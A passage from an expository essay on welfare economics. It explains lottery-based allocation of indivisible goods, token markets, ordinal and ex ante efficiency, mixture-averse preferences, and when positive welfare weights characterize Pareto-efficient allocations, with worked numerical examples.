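5. It holds one draw that gives everybody the chances they bought.

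A theorem that Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1946 makes the last step possible. If each person's chances of receiving the different goods add up to one, and everyone's chances of receiving each good add up to the number available, then some lottery over complete assignments produces exactly those chances.

Indivisible items make the set of possible utilities non-convex, and lotteries make it convex again. If people maximize expected utility, an even draw between two allocations gives each person the average of their two utilities. With draws at all odds allowed, the four points in Alice and George's table become the corners of a filled-in shape. One upper edge runs from (5, 0) to (2, 4), and (3, 1) lies below it, so a draw between the allocations at the ends of that edge can give both people more than (3, 1). Preferences over lotteries are also convex, because the utility of a mixture of two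 lotteries is the weighted average of their utilities.

Now suppose there is one unit each of three goods, a, b and c. Ann and Bob value them at 1, 0.8 and 0, while Cara values them at 1, 0.2 and 0. Each person has one token.

The prices are 5/3 for a, 4/3 for b and 0 for c. Cara can spend her token on a 60% chance of a, which is worth 0.6 to her, or on a 75% chance of b, which is worth only 0.15. She buys the chance of a and gets c the other 40% of the time. Either purchase is worth 0.6 to Ann and to Bob, so they are willing to divide what Cara leaves. Each of them gets a 20% chance of a, a 50% chance of b and a 30% chance of c. The office can produce these chances by drawing one of four assignments.

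| Probability | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | b | c | a |
| 30% | c | b | a |
| 20% | a | b | c |
| 20% | b | a | c |

Ann, Bob and Cara each have an expected utility of 0.6. If each had instead received an equal chance of every good, Ann and Bob would still have had 0.6, but Cara only 0.4. So equal budgets make Cara better off and nobody worse off.

The whole gain goes to Cara here, but it would be spread more widely under other budgets. At the same prices, Ann and Bob could have 13/12 of a token each and Cara 10/12. Cara would then get an even chance of a or c, worth 0.5, and Ann and Bob would each get a 25% chance of a, 50% of b and 25% of c, worth 0.65. Both market outcomes have a total utility of 1.8, the maximum with equal weights, compared with 1.6 for the equal lotteries.

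Hylland and Zeckhauser observe that such weights always exist once the market has cleared, but that they depend on what people report. If the office fixed the weights in advance and maximized the weighted sum of reported utilities, people could get better goods by multiplying all the utilities they report by ten, which would have no effect in the token market.

### Why tokens, and why the cheapest lottery

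For the flats, the proof of the first welfare theorem had a gap when somebody could afford a favourite good and still had tokens left over. *Foundations of pseudomarkets* (Miralles and Pycia, 2021) gives an example with one unit of x, two units of y and three people. The first person prefers x, the second prefers y, and the third likes both equally. Everyone has one token, x costs 2 and y is free. The first and third people each buy half a chance of x, and the market clears. But the third person's half chance of x is wasted, since the first would gain from it and the third would be just as happy with y.

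Hylland and Zeckhauser therefore require the office to choose the *cheapest* of the lotteries that a person likes best. The third person then gets y, and the price of x falls to 1, so the first person can buy it outright. The rule also closes the gap in the proof, because any lottery that Bob likes as much as his own must now cost at least as much. Otherwise the office would have chosen it.

People also need to start with tokens rather than equal shares of the goods, because equal shares can leave no prices that clear the market. Suppose that there is one place at school A and two at school B, and that two children prefer A while the third prefers B. With one token each, A costs 2 and B is free, so the first two children get an even chance of each school and the third goes to B. If each child instead started with a third of a place at A and two thirds of a place at B, the third child would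 want to sell the share of A, but the other two could pay only with their own shares. If A costs more than B, each of them can afford exactly the third of A they already own, and part of A goes unsold. If A costs no more than B, both can afford a full place at A and want one, but there is only one place.

Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that with token budgets, market-clearing prices always exist. Raising the price of whatever is in short supply may not be enough to find them, because a higher price can increase demand. Suppose someone spends one token on a chance of *a*, at a price of 2, and a chance of *b*, at 0.5. They get a one-third chance of *a* and a two-thirds chance of *b*. If the price of *b* rises to 0.6, they can afford less of *a* and must make up the difference with *b*, so their chance of *b* rises to about 71%.

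People may also gain by lying about their preferences when the group is small. In one of Hylland and Zeckhauser's examples, three people value three places at (100, 90, 0), (100, 60, 0) and (100, 10, 0), and the second person can raise their expected utility from 53.3 to 55 by claiming to value the middle place at 77. The lie raises the price of the middle place, so the first person buys less of it. In a version with 81 people and 27 places of each kind, the same lie would lower the liar's expected utility, because one person hardly affects the prices.

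With equal budgets, nobody prefers anyone else's lottery, because everybody chose from the same options. The office could also favour some people by giving them more tokens. Hylland and Zeckhauser do not say how much better off someone would be with twice the budget.

### The second welfare theorem for lotteries

The efficiency proof starts with a market equilibrium and shows that its allocation is efficient. Miralles and Pycia prove the converse, that when each person receives one good, every efficient allocation of lotteries is a competitive equilibrium for some budgets of tokens.

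Debreu's separation argument does not quite establish this. Suppose school 1 has three places and schools 2 and 3 have one each. Two children value schools 1, 2 and 3 at ½, 0 and 1, and two value them at 0, 1 and ½. One efficient allocation gives each child in the first pair an even chance of schools 1 and 3, and each child in the second pair an even chance of schools 1 and 2. The separating hyperplane could make school 3 expensive and the other two free, but then the second pair would choose a certain place at school 2. Prices of 0, 1 and 1, with a budget of half a token for each child, do support the allocation.

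Miralles and Pycia show that one can always tilt the hyperplane away from bad prices like these. Their proof looks at changes in the total supply:

1. Suppose that some change δ in the supply would make it possible to help somebody without harming anybody.
2. Suppose also that an opposite change, −εδ, would still leave everyone at least as well off as before.
3. Mix the two plans in the proportions ε to 1. The changes cancel, so the mixture uses the original supply. Since expected utility is linear, it helps somebody and harms nobody.
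4. This is impossible if the allocation was efficient, so the improvements lie on one side only.

With finitely many goods and expected utility, the sets that the hyperplane has to separate have flat sides. The set of improvements therefore extends from the supply point at an angle, so some hyperplane separates the sets without touching any improvement. In Arrow's exceptional case, no such hyperplane exists because of a curved edge.

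The theorem can fail again when people receive bundles and each item has its own price, as the concert tickets show. Lotteries do not help, because the allocation is still efficient when they are available and the problem with the prices remains. One plan gives Alice an even chance of two Friday or two Saturday tickets and gives George one ticket for each night. Their expected utilities would be 2.5 and 3, and the plan would use two tickets for each night on average. But no lottery could carry it out, because whenever Alice gets both tickets for one night, George cannot get his ticket for that night.

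Miralles and Pycia call an allocation *strongly efficient* if no plan can improve on it, even one that is feasible only on average. They prove that every strongly efficient allocation of bundles has supporting prices. Conversely, a market equilibrium is strongly efficient if everyone buys the cheapest of their best lotteries and every good with a positive price sells out. Strongly efficient allocations do not always exist, but they do in course allocation when students are never indifferent between two bundles. Letting the students choose their bundles in turn produces one.

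### When the office knows only the rankings

Reporting utilities is harder than ranking goods, and many offices only ask for rankings. A common procedure puts people in random order and lets each take their favourite remaining good. The result is efficient *ex post*, meaning that after the draw nobody can gain without someone else losing. It need not be efficient *ex ante*, the sense used for the flats, where people compare their lotteries before the draw.

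Sometimes we can see the loss from rankings alone. Manea (2009) describes an example from Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin in which two people rank four goods a, b, c, d, and two others rank them b, a, d, c. The table gives the chances that a person in the first pair receives each good.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Alternative | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

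The second pair's chances are the same, but with a and b swapped and c and d swapped. Under the alternative, everyone has a better chance of getting their first choice, the same chance of getting one of their top two and a better chance of getting one of their top three. Everyone therefore gains, whatever utilities underlie their rankings. Economists say the alternative *stochastically dominates* the old lottery.

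Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, call an allocation *ordinally efficient* if no other allocation dominates it in this way. Ex ante efficiency implies ordinal efficiency, which in turn implies ex post efficiency. Their *probabilistic serial* rule always produces an ordinally efficient allocation. Everyone builds up probability of receiving their favourite available good at the same speed, and moves to their next choice when it runs out. In the example, the first pair share a while the second pair share b, and then they share c and d. This gives the alternative in the table.

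When everyone ranks the goods alike, ordinal efficiency rules out very little. The chances of getting one of the top two goods, for example, add up to two across people, so one person's chance can rise only if somebody else's falls. No allocation that uses the best goods first can therefore dominate another that does the same. Equal lotteries for Ann, Bob and Cara are ordinally efficient, although the token market improves on them.

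In *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, McLennan (2002) connected these allocations to welfare weights by showing that every ordinally efficient allocation maximizes the sum of expected utilities for some utilities that fit the rankings. If Ann, Bob and Cara all valued the goods at 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, the sum would be 1.5 however the office distributed the chances, so equal lotteries would maximize it. But these are not their actual utilities, so the theorem shows only that equal lotteries could be efficient, as far as the office can tell from the rankings.

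An office may know more or less than people's rankings. In *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010), each person has a set of plausible utility functions, which could reflect choices between lotteries or just a list of top choices. A lottery is undominated if no single alternative is an improvement under every plausible combination of utilities. Carroll proves that an undominated lottery maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with strictly positive weights, for at least one plausible combination.

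A little extra information can let the office make everyone better off. Suppose it asks Ann, Bob and Cara whether they would rather have b or toss a coin for a or c. Ann and Bob choose b, and Cara chooses the coin. The office can now replace Cara's chance of b with equal extra chances of a and c, and do the reverse for Ann and Bob. This gives the allocation with utilities of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.5. The office can tell from the answers that all three gain, without knowing anyone's utilities.

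Carroll's proof treats each combination of plausible utilities and positive weights as a possible planner. If a lottery is undominated, for each rival lottery some planner considers the undominated one at least as good. A separating hyperplane argument then shows that one planner considers it at least as good as *every* rival. This step requires the set of plausible utility functions to be convex. To see why, suppose the office knows that someone is not indifferent between a and b, but does not know which they prefer. A coin toss between the two is undominated, because any lottery that favours one might be worse. Yet anyone with a strict preference would rather have one of the two for certain. The set must also exclude its boundary, and the number of possible outcomes must be finite.

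If the office knows everyone's utilities exactly, each set contains one function, and Carroll's theorem gives strictly positive weights for every efficient lottery. Combined with Miralles and Pycia's theorem, this implies that all three descriptions agree again when each person receives one good by lottery.

Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, extend Carroll's result to a broader theory of choice that allows cyclic preferences. They also show that a lottery over efficient outcomes can be inefficient when preferences are uncertain. Suppose an office must decide whether Alice, Bob or nobody does an unpleasant task. Each strongly prefers not to do it. Each cares less about whether the other does it or nobody does, and the office does not know which of those two they prefer. Giving the task to Alice is undominated, and so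 is giving it to Bob, but both would rather leave it undone than toss a coin to decide who does it.

### People who dislike mixing lotteries

Under expected utility, a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. Dillenberger and Segal (2024), in *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, study people who consider the mixture worse. Some well-known alternatives to expected utility, including cumulative prospect theory, imply that risk-averse people have such preferences. Some experiments have found that people like mixing, and others that they dislike it.

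Mark Machina pointed out in 1984 that people can also dislike mixing for practical reasons, if they have to prepare before they know the result. Suppose that three identical households value flats a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and 0. Before the draw, each can prepare for one flat, perhaps by enrolling a child at the nearest school, and gains another 0.2 if it gets that flat. With an equal chance of each flat, a household's expected utility is about 0.57. If one household instead gets b for certain and the other two toss a coin for a and c, the first has 0.7 and the others have 0.6. All three gain, even though their preferences are identical. If they did not have to prepare before the draw, no change to the equal lotteries could help them all.

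Dillenberger and Segal prove that when everyone strictly dislikes mixing, efficient allocations give almost everyone a lottery with at most two outcomes. For any three goods, at most one person can have a lottery that includes all three. If 10,000 children compete for 1,000 places at each of ten schools, at most 120 children can have lotteries with more than two outcomes, because there are 120 ways to choose three schools.

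To see why, suppose two children rank the same three schools alike and each has some chance at all three. One could give up a little of their chance at the middle school for more chance at the best and the worst, and the other could do the opposite. If a child dislikes mixing, a small trade in either direction makes them better off at the rate that would otherwise leave them indifferent. The two can therefore find a rate between their own at which both gain. Under expected utility, two people can also both gain if they value the middle good differently relative to the other two. Ann and Bob can both have chances of a, b and c only because their utilities are the same.

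In a continuum of people who agree on the best good, Dillenberger and Segal also find market prices at which the allocation is efficient and nobody prefers another person's lottery. The mixing again happens across the population, as it did when some Cleos bought x and others bought y, so identical people may receive different lotteries that they find equally good.

An office might also assign these lotteries by lot, so that nobody suspects it of favouritism. Whether the extra draw harms people depends on how they regard it. If they multiply the probabilities of the two draws together, they face the kind of mixture they dislike and are all worse off. If they are indifferent between the lotteries, and therefore to a draw among them, the extra draw is harmless. Dillenberger and Segal think that experiments favour the second view.

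If the three households draw lots for the certain flat first and prepare afterwards, their expected utility before either draw is about 0.63. If they have to prepare before both draws, it falls back to 0.57.

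## 2020 to 2024: Efficient allocations that positive weights miss

When each person receives one good by lottery, every efficient allocation maximizes some weighted sum of utilities in which everyone's weight is positive. In other economies, such weights may not exist, even if the utility possibility set is convex. They also don't exist in Arrow's exceptional case, where no prices support the allocation.

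In that economy there is one unit each of x and y. Ann's utility is y + √x, and Bob cares only about x. Suppose a planner gives Bob a weight of 1 and Ann a positive weight of a. Ann gets all of y, because Bob has no use for it. If she also gets an amount s of x, the weighted sum is

$$(1 - s) + a\,(1 + \sqrt{s}),$$

which is largest at s = a²/4, as long as a is no more than 2.

| Ann's weight | x given to Ann | Bob's utility | Ann's utility |
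|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

Ann gets some x if her weight is positive, however small, because √x has infinite slope at zero. So no positive weights lead the planner to give all of x to Bob and all of y to Ann, although this allocation is efficient. With a weight of zero on Ann, the planner might choose it, but would be indifferent between giving her the y and throwing it away.

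On a graph with Bob's utility on the horizontal axis and Ann's on the vertical axis, the edge of the utility possibility set starts at (0, 2) and curves down to (1, 1), getting steeper until it is vertical. From there it runs straight down to (1, 0). Every point on the curve is efficient, including (1, 1), but the points below (1, 1) on the vertical segment are not. To find the best point for given weights, we push a straight line outwards until it is about to leave the set. If both weights are positive, the line slopes downwards and never stops at (1, 1). A vertical line touches (1, 1), but it also touches the rest of the segment.

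### Four sets of utilities

Let U be a closed and convex utility possibility set, and let $U^P$ be its efficient points. Let $U^{++}$ be the points that maximize a weighted sum with strictly positive weights, and $U^{+}$ the points that do so with weights that are nonnegative and not all zero. Finally, let $\operatorname{cl}(U^{++})$ contain the points of $U^{++}$ and all their limits. Che and colleagues put the four sets in order:

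$$U^{++} \subseteq U^P \subseteq \operatorname{cl}(U^{++}) \subseteq U^{+}.$$

We have already seen that a maximum with positive weights is efficient, which gives the left inclusion. For the right inclusion, take a sequence of points in $U^{++}$ that converges, and rescale each point's weights to add up to one. A subsequence of these weight vectors also converges, though some of the limit weights may be zero, and the limit point maximizes the weighted sum with these limit weights.

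The inclusion in the middle is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell published in 1953. It implies that positive weights can get as close as we like to any efficient point, as they do to (1, 1) in the table. Their proof used John von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory. For a bounded set U, the argument can go as follows:

1. Let $\bar{u}$ be an efficient point. A planner picks a point u in U, and an opponent picks weights φ that add up to one and are all at least ε, a small positive number. The planner wants to make $\varphi \cdot (u - \bar{u})$ as large as possible, and the opponent wants to make it as small as possible.
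2. By the minimax theorem, there are choices $u_\varepsilon$ and $\varphi_\varepsilon$ from which neither player gains by deviating. So $u_\varepsilon$ maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights.
3. The planner could have picked $\bar{u}$ and scored zero, so $u_\varepsilon$ scores at least zero. The opponent could not push the score any lower, so $u_\varepsilon$ is at least as good as $\bar{u}$ for all the weights the opponent could have picked.
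4. Let ε shrink to zero. The opponent can then put almost all the weight on any one person, so a limit of the points $u_\varepsilon$ must be at least as good as $\bar{u}$ for every person. Since $\bar{u}$ is efficient, the limit is $\bar{u}$ itself.

Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gave a new proof and used the theorem to show that the efficient points form a single piece without holes. A planner can therefore move gradually between any two efficient points without passing through an inefficient one. Bitran and Magnanti (1977), in *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance*, extended the theorem to some unbounded sets and to other ways of ranking points. The theorem can fail in infinitely many dimensions. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB Theorems*, construct an example, a convex set with an efficient point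 that is isolated from all the others and is not optimal for any strictly positive weights.

### When a limit is inefficient

If every limit were efficient, $U^P$ and $\operatorname{cl}(U^{++})$ would be the same set. With two people, every limit is efficient. If Bob and Ann both have positive weights in the limit, the limit is efficient. Suppose instead that only Bob has a positive weight in the limit, and that the limit is inefficient. Bob has his maximum utility there, so some other point must give him the same utility and Ann more, say 1 instead of 0.5. The points that approach the limit are efficient and cannot give Bob more than his maximum, so each must give Ann at least 1. They therefore cannot approach a point that gives her 0.5.

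With three people, the limit can be inefficient. Che and colleagues adapt an example from the 1953 paper and from Bitran and Magnanti. One plan gives persons 1, 2 and 3 the utilities V = (0, 1, 1). The other plans give utilities on a circular arc from K = (0, 1, 0) to, say, (0.8, 0.6, 0), with $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = 1$. Lotteries make all mixtures of these plans possible, and the resulting set of utilities is shaped like part of a tilted cone with its tip at V.

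To choose a point on the arc, the planner can use that point's first two coordinates as the weights on persons 1 and 2. The weighted sum is then 1 at that point and lower everywhere else on the arc. At V, the sum is person 2's weight plus person 3's, so person 3's weight must be at most 1 minus person 2's.

| Utilities | Weight on person 1 | Weight on person 2 | Largest possible weight on person 3 |
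|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| (0.02, 0.9998, 0) | 0.02 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

These points are all efficient, and they converge to K. But K is inefficient, because V is better for person 3 and equally good for the other two. Near K, person 3's weight is tiny even compared with person 1's, and at K only person 2 has positive weight. Every efficient point in this example already has positive weights, so including limits adds an inefficient point and no missing efficient ones.

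### Maximizing in rounds

Limits admit too much because they keep only the final weights and lose the order in which people's weights vanished. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, describe the efficient points exactly by maximizing several times. Start with $U^0 = U$. In each round t, choose weights $\varphi^t$ and keep only the best of the remaining points:

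$$U^t = \arg\max_{u \in U^{t-1}} \sum_i \varphi_i^t u_i.$$

No weight may be negative. Each round after the first must give a positive weight to everyone who had one in the previous round and to at least one more person, so there are at most as many rounds as people. Everyone must have a positive weight in the last round. The theorem is that a point of a closed convex set is efficient if and only if it remains after all the rounds for some such sequence of weights.

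Two rounds are enough for Ann and Bob. In the first, Bob's weight is 1 and Ann's is 0, so Bob gets all of x and only the vertical segment remains. In the second, both weights are 1. Bob's utility is the same at every remaining point, so the planner chooses the point where Ann's utility is highest, which is (1, 1).

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. If some point v made somebody better off than u and nobody worse off, v would score at least as high as u in every round, so it would remain as long as u did. In the last round everyone's weight is positive, so v would score higher than u.

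### The proof through faces

To prove the other direction, we start with an efficient point and find the rounds. The proof uses the *faces* of a convex set. If a point of a face lies strictly between two points of the set, those two points are also in the face. The faces of a cube are its corners, edges, six sides and the cube itself. A face is *exposed* if it consists of all the points in the set that maximize some weighted sum, where the weights may be negative.

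All the faces of a cube are exposed, but sets with curved edges can have faces that are not. In the area inside a running track, the point where a straight meets a bend is an unexposed face, because a ruler laid against the edge at that point also touches the whole straight. For Ann and Bob, (1, 1) is a point of this kind.

Che and colleagues' proof has five main steps:

1. *Add all the lower points.* If some utilities are possible, also include every combination in which they are lower. This does not change which points are efficient.

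2. *Find the efficient point's face.* Every point u lies in the interior of exactly one face, where a single point counts as its own interior. If u is efficient, so is every other point on this face. To see why, suppose that some other point u′ on the face were worse than v for somebody and better for nobody. Because u is in the interior, we could continue the line from u′ to u a little way past u without leaving the face. Mixing the end of that line with v in the right proportions would give a point that improved on u.

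3. *Reach the face in stages.* A known theorem of convex geometry guarantees that even a face that is not exposed becomes exposed after finitely many rounds. We take an exposed face of the set, then an exposed face of that face, and so on. Each has fewer dimensions than the one before.

4. *Remove negative weights.* The theorem in step 3 allows negative weights. Because of the points added in step 1, anyone whose weight has been zero so far cannot have a negative weight now. Otherwise, lowering that person's utility would increase the sum without limit. If someone who already had a positive weight now has a negative one, we can add a large multiple of the previous round's weights. All the remaining points tied in that round, so this adds the same amount to each and does not change which ones are best.

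5. *Show that everyone eventually counts.* If someone's weight were zero in every round, we could lower that person's utility and the resulting point would still survive. The face would then contain an inefficient point, contrary to step 2.

For example, suppose the second round's weights for Bob and Ann were −3 and 1. Every remaining allocation gives Bob a utility of 1, so adding 4 to his weight adds 4 to every score. The weights become 1 and 1, and the planner still chooses (1, 1).

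Later rounds may have to give weight to people already weighted in earlier rounds. In another example, adapted from Che and colleagues, the first round gives equal weights to persons 1 and 2 and none to person 3, and the best points are mixtures of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the next round gave weight only to person 3, the planner would always choose (0, 1, 1). But an even mixture is also efficient, and the planner can still choose it if the next round's weights are 2, 1 and 1.

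The procedure generalizes letting people choose one at a time. Che and colleagues note that Columbia University assigns campus housing in a similar way. Groups of students take turns choosing a suite, and the members of each group then presumably negotiate over the suite's rooms.

The rounds also help economists study how the whole efficient set changes. Three of the four economists had already used them to find conditions under which the efficient decisions move upwards when people's preferences shift towards higher decisions. They needed an exact description of the set, because the points that an approximation added or left out could have moved differently.

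### How close this is to a weighted sum

A single maximization can replace the rounds if weights can be *infinitesimal*, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. If Bob's weight is 1 and Ann's is an infinitesimal ε, giving Ann any ordinary amount of x lowers Bob's term in the weighted sum by more than it raises hers. The planner therefore leaves all of x with Bob, but still gives Ann the y because her weight is positive.

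This is close to an ordinary weighted sum in a precise sense. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 2002 that a complete and consistent ranking of utility combinations comes from a sum with positive weights exactly when it meets three conditions:

- *Pareto principle.* If one combination is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
- *Invariance.* The ranking stays the same if we add a constant to each person's utility, or multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number.
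- *Continuity.* A small enough change in people's utilities does not reverse a strict ranking.

Che and colleagues prove that rankings by rounds satisfy the first two conditions and a weaker form of the third. The weaker form requires that, for any strict ranking, at least one person's utility can change slightly without reversing it. For example, (1, 1) ranks above (1, 0) when Bob comes first. A small change in Ann's utility would not affect this, but lowering Bob's utility from 1 to 0.999 would reverse it.

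Because the ranking is not fully continuous, a planner who used it for other decisions would let Ann lose everything to spare Bob the smallest loss. The theorem shows only that some such priority fits the efficient allocation, and gives no reason to adopt it.

In the *Supplement to “‘Near’ Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima”* (2024), Che and colleagues give two further descriptions of the efficient points, both for positive utilities. One replaces the planner with a series of negotiations among growing groups. Each round maximizes the product of the participants' utilities, each raised to a power that represents that person's bargaining strength. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the same theorem applies. But adding a constant to one person's utility can change the ranking. With equal bargaining strength, (2, 2) ranks above (1, 3) because the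 products are 4 and 3. Adding 10 to the first person's utility in both cases makes the products 24 and 33, which reverses the ranking.

The other description uses a single maximization of the smallest of several weighted sums. For Ann and Bob, one such function is

$$W = \min\left\{u_B,\ \frac{u_A + u_B}{2}\right\}.$$

Bob's utility cannot exceed 1, so neither can W, and W equals 1 only at (1, 1). The division by 2 is needed because without it W would also equal 1 at (1, 0), where nobody gets the y. Che and colleagues exclude functions like this undivided version by requiring the sum in which everyone has a positive weight to be the smallest, or tied for smallest, at every maximum.

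### When one round is enough

Che and colleagues also show that strictly positive weights reach every efficient point exactly when each efficient point belongs to an exposed face that contains only efficient points. The faces here are those of U with all the lower points added. For Ann and Bob, (1, 1) fails this condition because the point alone is a face but not an exposed one, and the vertical segment, which is exposed, contains inefficient points.

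U always meets the test if it is a *polyhedron*, a set with finitely many flat sides. If positive weights choose one point in the interior of a face, they choose the whole face. $U^{++}$ is therefore made up of finitely many faces, each including its own edges, so it contains all its limits. By the 1953 theorem, these limits include every efficient point.

In particular, one round is enough if the feasible choices form a polyhedron and every utility function is *piecewise-linear and concave*, meaning it is the minimum of finitely many linear functions, each possibly with a constant added. Lotteries over finitely many flats meet both conditions, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

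Ann's utility meets the condition if we replace √x with a chain of straight line segments. Suppose the first segment runs from x = 0 to x = 0.0001, where √x is 0.01. Its slope is 100, and all the later slopes are smaller. If Ann's weight is 0.005 and Bob's is 1, moving a little x from Bob to Ann adds at most half as much to the weighted sum as it takes away, so the planner leaves all of x with Bob and gives Ann the y.

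The missing points may matter in practice even though straight lines can approximate any concave function as closely as we like, because a closer approximation requires more extreme weights. If the first line ends at x = 0.000001, its slope is 1,000, and Ann's weight can be no more than a thousandth of Bob's.

In the 2020 working paper, Che and colleagues give a different condition. If people with concave utilities divide a fixed supply of goods, and everyone wants more of every good, nonnegative weights never choose an inefficient point. A planner will then give nothing to anyone with a weight of zero. Positive weights may still miss efficient points. Suppose Bob's utility is x + y instead of x. Giving him everything is now efficient, and it is the only choice when Ann's weight is zero, but any positive weight on Ann still gives her some x.

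### Prices when people hold only some goods

Che and colleagues use the same geometry to extend the second welfare theorem. Many versions of the theorem assume that everyone holds some of every good. According to John Geanakoplos, Arrow realized how unrealistic this was while listening to Franco Modigliani talk about housing.

The extension requires that utilities be piecewise linear and concave, that each person hold something, and that whenever some of a good is left unused, someone would benefit from having more of it. Others may be indifferent to the good or even dislike it. Under these conditions, every efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium at strictly positive prices if people start with the goods it gives them.

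To prove this, consider the polyhedron formed by all stocks of goods that could leave everyone at least as well off as in the efficient allocation. It contains the existing supply, but no stock with less of one good and no more of any other. If such a smaller stock were enough, the leftover goods could make somebody better off, and the allocation would not be efficient. The existing supply is therefore an efficient point of this set when *less* of each good counts as better. The earlier result then gives each good a strictly positive weight, and these weights serve as prices.

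Since all prices are positive, everyone who holds something could consume a cheaper bundle. By the mixing argument from the separation proof, each person's bundle is therefore the best they can afford.

This argument applies to Ann and Bob once straight lines replace √x. If the first line has a slope of 100, x must cost at least 100 times as much as y for Ann to keep her y, so she owns at most 1/101 of the economy's wealth. With a slope of 1,000, x must cost at least 1,000 times as much, and her share is at most 1/1,001.

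## 2021: Many types who rank goods alike

Strictly positive weights reach every efficient lottery over finitely many flats, because the utility possibility set then has flat sides. If a new flat becomes available every day for years, there are so many different goods that the edge of the set is practically a curve. Positive weights can miss an efficient point on a curved edge, as they did in Arrow's exceptional case. Ortoleva and colleagues prove that positive weights miss no efficient allocation when people rank the goods alike and their types can be ordered by risk aversion. An office can also check whether such an allocation is efficient by comparing two types at a time, without knowing any weights or prices.

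Ortoleva and colleagues released these results as a working paper in August 2021. The research database IDEAS lists no later version, although Gerasimou cites one dated 2023.

### The model

Each good has a position x between 0 and X in a ranking that everyone shares, where 0 is the best. For flats, x could be the delay in years. The goods form a continuum, and the density f(x) gives the supply around each position. Everyone needs one good, any good is better than none, and there are enough for everybody.

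Type i has mass $\mu_i$ and a utility $u_i(x)$ that falls as x rises. Getting nothing has a utility of 0. A lottery for type i is a density $q_i(x)$, and its expected utility is

$$V_i(q_i) = \int_0^X u_i(x)\,q_i(x)\,dx.$$

An allocation is feasible if $\sum_i \mu_i q_i(x) \le f(x)$ at almost every x.

The important assumption is about how the types differ. At every x,

$$\frac{u_1''(x)}{u_1'(x)} > \frac{u_2''(x)}{u_2'(x)} > \dots > \frac{u_N''(x)}{u_N'(x)}.$$

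Because a higher x means a worse good, each of these ratios is the usual measure of absolute risk aversion, so type 1 is the most risk-averse and type N the least. The condition also means that $u_i'/u_{i+1}'$ rises with x. As the goods get worse, the harm from a further small drop in quality grows for the more risk-averse type relative to the other.

The households waiting for flats fit this pattern. A patient household loses 2 units of utility if it gets a flat in a year instead of now, 5 more if it waits three years, and another 3 if it gets no flat. An urgent household loses 7, 2 and 1 at the same steps. The ratio of the patient household's loss to the urgent one's rises from about 0.3 to 2.5 to 3, so the patient household is more risk-averse.

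If people discount a flat's value at a constant rate r per year, the utility of a flat received in x years is $e^{-rx}$ and the measure of risk aversion is −r. Everyone with such a utility prefers a coin toss between a flat now and one in two years to a certain flat in one year, and more impatient people prefer it more strongly. Ortoleva and colleagues also consider schools. Some parents see large differences among the best schools and hardly any among the rest, while others care more evenly about each step in the ranking.

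### Who gets the middle

With two types, call the more risk-averse one P (for patient or prudent) and the other I (for impatient or imprudent). The planner puts a weight of α on P and 1 − α on I. Leaving a good unused while somebody gets a worse one would be a waste, so the planner uses the best goods up to some position $\bar X$, where there is exactly one for each person. I gets whatever P does not. The weighted sum of utilities is therefore

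$$(1-\alpha)\int_0^{\bar X} u_I(x) f(x)\,dx + \mu_P \int_0^{\bar X} g(x)\,q_P(x)\,dx, \qquad g(x) = \alpha u_P(x) - (1-\alpha)u_I(x).$$

The first term is fixed, so the planner should give P the goods for which g is highest.

The order of risk aversion gives g a single peak. Its slope is

$$g'(x) = u_I'(x)\left[\alpha\,\frac{u_P'(x)}{u_I'(x)} - (1-\alpha)\right].$$

The ratio in the brackets rises with x, so the bracketed expression can change sign only once, from negative to positive. Since $u_I'$ is negative, g either rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises and then falls.

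Now imagine lowering a horizontal line onto the graph of g until the goods above the line are just enough for all of P. Because g has a single peak, these goods form one block. Ortoleva and colleagues name the three possible patterns by who gets the goods, from best to worst:

- *IP.* I gets the best goods and P the rest.
- *PI.* P gets the best goods and I the rest.
- *IPI.* P gets a block in the middle, and I gets a lottery between better and worse goods.

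Of the three efficient allocations in the first table of flats, the one that gives each patient household a flat in one year has the pattern IPI, and the other two have the patterns PI and IP. In slides for a talk, Ortoleva and colleagues describe giving the best items to those who want them most as the general rule, and the lottery as only sometimes necessary.

Suppose flats become available at a steady rate of 30 a year for five years, and 50 patient and 50 impatient households each need one. The planner gives every household equal weight. A flat in $x$ years is worth $e^{-x}$ to an impatient household, so a year's wait reduces its value by 63%.

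If patient households discount at 10% a year, the planner houses all the impatient ones first, which takes 20 months. If patient households discount at 25%, the planner houses 35 impatient households in the first 14 months, all the patient ones in the next 20, and then the last 15 impatient ones. At month 14, waiting another 20 months would reduce the utility of a household of either type by about 0.26 units. After that, the same extra wait reduces a patient household's utility more, because a flat is already worth so little to an impatient one.

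The number of impatient households matters for the same reason. If there are only a few, the planner can house them all before the wait gets long. As their number grows, the last ones in the queue lose less and less from further delay, and beyond some point the planner moves them to the end.

### An example with exact blocks

Quality gives simpler formulas than delay. Let quality z be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and let each type have a mass of ½. P's utility is z and I's is z². Then

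$$g(z) = \alpha z - (1-\alpha)z^2,$$

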